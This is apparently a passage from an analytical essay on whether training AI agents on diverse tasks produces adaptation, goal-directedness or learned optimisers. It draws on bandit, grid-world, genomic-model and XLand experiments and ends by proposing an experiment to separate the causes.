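In the top row, the risky arm is the better one in about 16% of tasks, but the agent would lose more reward by testing the arm in every task than it would gain in those few, so the best agent never tests it. Doubling the diversity makes learning worthwhile. Halving the noise or giving the agent ten times as many pulls also makes it worthwhile, even at the original diversity.

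The RL² networks that Lange and Sprekeler trained showed the same two kinds of behaviour, and the boundary between them moved with the number of pulls roughly as the theory predicts. Networks on the non-learning side chose the safe arm even in tests where the risky arm was better. A learning network's internal activity settled into one of two states, depending on which arm was better, while a non-learning network's activity settled into a single state.

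The researchers then trained 1,000 networks on tasks close to the boundary, where learning was slightly the better strategy. The networks differed only in their random starting points. Some learned to test the risky arm, and others never tried it. Farther from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike. So near the boundary, training on the same tasks, with the same diversity, can produce either a network that learns or one that follows a fixed strategy.

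A grid-world experiment gave a similar result with the range of tasks held fixed. The grid contained a small reward that was always in the same place, a medium one with five possible locations and a large one with eleven. After collecting a reward, the agent returned to the start. Agents trained with short lifetimes walked repeatedly to the small reward. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one. Agents that had learned to search also switched to the small reward near the end, when there wasn't enough time to reach the better one again. By most behavioural standards, this is more agent-like than always walking the same path, and it came from a longer lifetime without any increase in diversity.

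### From diverse tasks to agency, step by step

The AI experiments suggest a short argument:

1. Researchers trained agents on increasingly diverse tasks.
2. The agents became able to adapt to tasks they hadn't met before.
3. Adaptation is a mark of agency.
4. So diverse environments breed agency.

The training tasks became more diverse, but the agents and training methods also changed. The network that Wang and colleagues trained on slot machines in 2016 had 48 memory units, while the Adaptive Agent of 2023 had 353 million weights, a teacher, a curriculum and reward summed over several trials. In DeepMind's own comparisons, the agent did far worse without the right kind of memory or without a curriculum, even though the pool of tasks was just as diverse.

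A defender of the argument can reply that diversity can cause adaptation even if other conditions are also needed, just as a spark causes a fire that also needs fuel and oxygen. The test is whether adaptation changes when only diversity changes, and in some experiments it does. OmniRL adapted to new worlds far better after training on 10,000 worlds than on 100, with the same number of training sequences, and Raventós and colleagues found a comparable shift in regression. These results would be hard to explain if diversity played no causal role.

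These results are about adapting to new tasks, however. Adaptation itself needs very little diversity. The eleven-armed bandit on which Wang and colleagues' network learned to give up reward for information had only ten possible tasks, one for each arm that might hold the prize. The imaginary controller that experiments with its heating buttons needs just two kinds of building. A broad range of tasks adds the ability to cope with rules that training didn't include, but it doesn't guarantee adaptation, as VMPO's failure in Alchemy showed.

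### Chosen variation and natural selection

Another objection is that designers pick variation that rewards adaptation. AnyMDP's worlds are built so that valuable states are hard to find, which rewards exploration. OmniRL did much worse when trained on Garnet's worlds, which are also random, than when trained on AnyMDP's. If only well-chosen variation works, the cause may be how the variation was chosen rather than diversity itself.

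The objection narrows the claim but doesn't refute it. In Stephens's model, too, only one pattern of change favours learning, and natural patterns such as the seasons arise without a designer. But the objection does mean that counting environments is a poor way to predict what training will produce, including which goals an agent will learn. In the CoinRun experiments, a little variation in the coin's position led agents to pursue the coin, which a great deal of variation in the terrain had failed to do.

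Training also differs from natural selection, so a result about one may not hold for the other. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two only as an analogy, and point out a difference that could matter. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain indirectly and in far less detail than the finished brain contains. This favours compact, general ways of producing behaviour. Gradient descent, the usual training method, sets each weight directly, without that pressure.

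The reasoning about when learning is worthwhile does carry over, because it depends only on average payoffs across environments. The difficulties are similar too. In the simulations of *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, learning takes time away from foraging, and a random network gains nothing from it. The time spent learning could therefore shrink to zero before the network evolved to use it. The researchers prevented this by fixing the learning period at 20 episodes for the first 10,000 generations. After that, learning persisted under a broad range of conditions. RL² can run into the same problem when early exploration reduces reward.

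Animals and trained networks differ, however, in where their goals come from. An animal that fails to find food may die, whether or not anything measures its performance. A trained network has a reward function that somebody wrote, and its failures have consequences only through the training algorithm. If agency requires a system to have its own norms, as Barandiaran and colleagues hold, then natural selection acts on things that already have them, and adding tasks to a training set does not supply them.

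### Learners that don't act

A more basic problem with inferring agency from adaptation is that systems with no goals or actions can also adapt in context. The Transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on regression only predicted numbers, yet with enough training tasks they learned a method that worked on new tasks.

A critic might object that those networks trained on problems laid out as lessons, with examples followed by a question. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) looked for in-context learning in Evo2, a model that had no such lessons. It was trained to predict the next letter (A, C, G or T) in DNA sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion weights and took roughly as much computation to train as Qwen3-14B, the language model they compared it with.

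The tests used 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit. A coding model, GPT-5-Codex, generated the rules by combining simple operations, and the researchers checked them. Each test used random letters for 0 and 1. With A for 0 and T for 1, an example of the flipping rule would be AAATATTA followed by TTTATAAT. The model being tested was given several examples of a rule and then had to apply it to a new string. Because the letters changed from test to test, it couldn't rely on a memorised code.

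In both kinds of model, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of examples doubled. Evo2 gained more from extra examples than the Qwen3 language models did, but less from increases in model size. Evo2 was best at copying and at local changes, while the Qwen3 models did better on rules that depended on a single bit or on a summary of the whole string.

The study is limited as evidence about diversity because it didn't compare a model trained on varied genomes with one trained on a few. It does help answer the complaint about designers, since nobody arranged the genomes of living things to teach in-context learning. Breslow and colleagues also regard learning that emerges this way as different in kind from learning that training explicitly rewards, and RL² agents learn in the second way.

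Evo2 adapts, but it doesn't try to bring anything about. It can't choose which examples it sees, and on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a system that can't affect an outcome has a goal-directedness of zero. So adaptation can't be enough for agency. It may still add something to a system that already acts for reward, as it did for the controller that experiments with its buttons. A reasonable view is that varied experience produces the ability to adapt and reward provides a goal to use it for.

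Language models don't fit neatly into this division. A model that has only learned to predict text can often pursue a goal once a prompt gives it one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this may be because people often act as optimisers, so a system that predicts people well may need machinery for reasoning about goals, and could use the same machinery to pursue them. On this view, human text can produce agency partly because agents wrote it, and DNA data lacks this source of agency however varied it is.

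### Whether diverse tasks favour learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues' argument is about optimisers, a narrower category than agents. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the cap's designer did the searching. Good behaviour in a wide range of conditions therefore doesn't show that a network is an optimiser. Anil Seth, in a variation on Godfrey-Smith's thesis, likewise distinguishes the complexity of behaviour from the complexity of the mechanism that produces it.

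Their toy model implies that a network gains more from doing its own optimising as the number of distinct situations grows. It assumes that building a search procedure takes the same training effort however many situations there are, on the grounds that search works much the same way everywhere.

They also give a reason why diversity might not be needed. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a very compact way of storing a complicated policy. For a single maze with 1,000 junctions, each offering two ways to go, a list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits. If a program that can search any maze takes 500 bits, the program is the simpler solution even though training includes only one maze. Storing the turns for ten mazes with 50 junctions each would take 500 bits, the same as the program. In this example, search is favoured when the total length of the solutions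 is large, so one long task can have the same effect as many short ones.

Other features of training could matter just as much. A limit on computing time favours stored habits over search, because searching is slow. Giving the network memory has the opposite effect, because it can then spread its calculations over many steps. Training that improves a network through small changes may never produce a search procedure if a partial one doesn't help performance.

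Evidence since 2019 supports parts of this. As the number of regression tasks grew, networks moved from stored answers towards a general method, and they did so sooner when large weights were penalised. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the pattern by how much a network has to store to memorise many tasks, which is close to the argument from simplicity. The evidence on network size is mixed. Hubinger and colleagues expected larger networks to be more likely to become optimisers. Larger networks did adapt better in XLand, but in the regression experiments they needed more tasks before they stopped memorising. Other findings fit less well. The general method can fade with further training, and in Banyan the agents with the most diverse tasks stopped getting better at learning new ones.

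None of this establishes that the networks search. Ridge regression has an objective, but its formula gives the answer directly, without trying alternatives. TD learning is closer to search because it improves an estimate step by step, but it doesn't compare plans. Richens and colleagues prove that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their environment, but not that they use it to plan. There is therefore much stronger evidence that diversity favours general methods than that it favours optimisers.

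### An experiment that could separate the causes

Lange and Sprekeler varied diversity while keeping the network and the reward the same. This is close to the experiment the argument needs, but they measured exploration and reward, not goal-directedness.

A fuller version could use XLand-MiniGrid, which is public and fast. Researchers would train identical agents with Transformer memory on 1, 2, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 sets of rules, keeping the reward and the number of trials per episode the same. Each agent would draw its tasks uniformly, so that no curriculum could favour one group. The rule sets would need to be equally complex and equally worth exploring at each level of diversity. Otherwise, a difference between agents might reflect the value of information instead of the number of rule sets.

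Practice is harder to control because, with the same total training, an agent with 100,000 rule sets practises each one a thousandth as much as an agent with 100. The researchers could run the experiment twice, once with total training held fixed and once with practice per rule set held fixed, and trust only results that appear both times. They would also need many runs at each level of diversity, because near a boundary like the one in the bandit experiment, half the agents might learn and half might not, and their average would describe neither group.

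The score alone can't measure goal-directedness, because a well-drilled habit can earn as much reward as a flexible plan. Suppose two agents choose the rewarded one of two actions 80% of the time in familiar tasks. Each scores 0.19 per choice on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. If the experimenter then reverses what the two actions do, one agent might recover to 80% within a few trials while the other falls to 50% and stays there. The first agent scores 0.19 again once it has recovered, and the second scores 0.

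Three further tests would help to show what the agents are pursuing:

- Separate the rewarded object from whatever usually accompanies it, as the CoinRun experiments did, and calculate goal-directedness towards each. An agent could earn no reward at all and still be strongly directed towards the wrong thing.
- Make the goal come true whatever the agent does. An agent that gathers ingredients only as a means to the goal should stop gathering them, given time to notice.
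- Block the usual route to the goal and leave open another that training rarely required, as in Spacer Tool.

Two comparison groups would test the other explanations. One would train on the same tasks with a single trial per episode, which removes the incentive to learn for later trials. The other would train only to predict the next observation in recordings of the first agents' play, which would show how much adaptation comes from varied data without acting.

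If goal-directedness rose with diversity even among agents with equal scores on familiar tasks, the case that diversity produces agency would be much stronger, at least for accounts of agency based on behaviour. But if agents trained on two rule sets passed the tests of goal-directedness as well as agents trained on 100,000 whenever the new rules were of a kind they had met, diversity would explain how widely the agents can pursue their goals, but not why they have goals.
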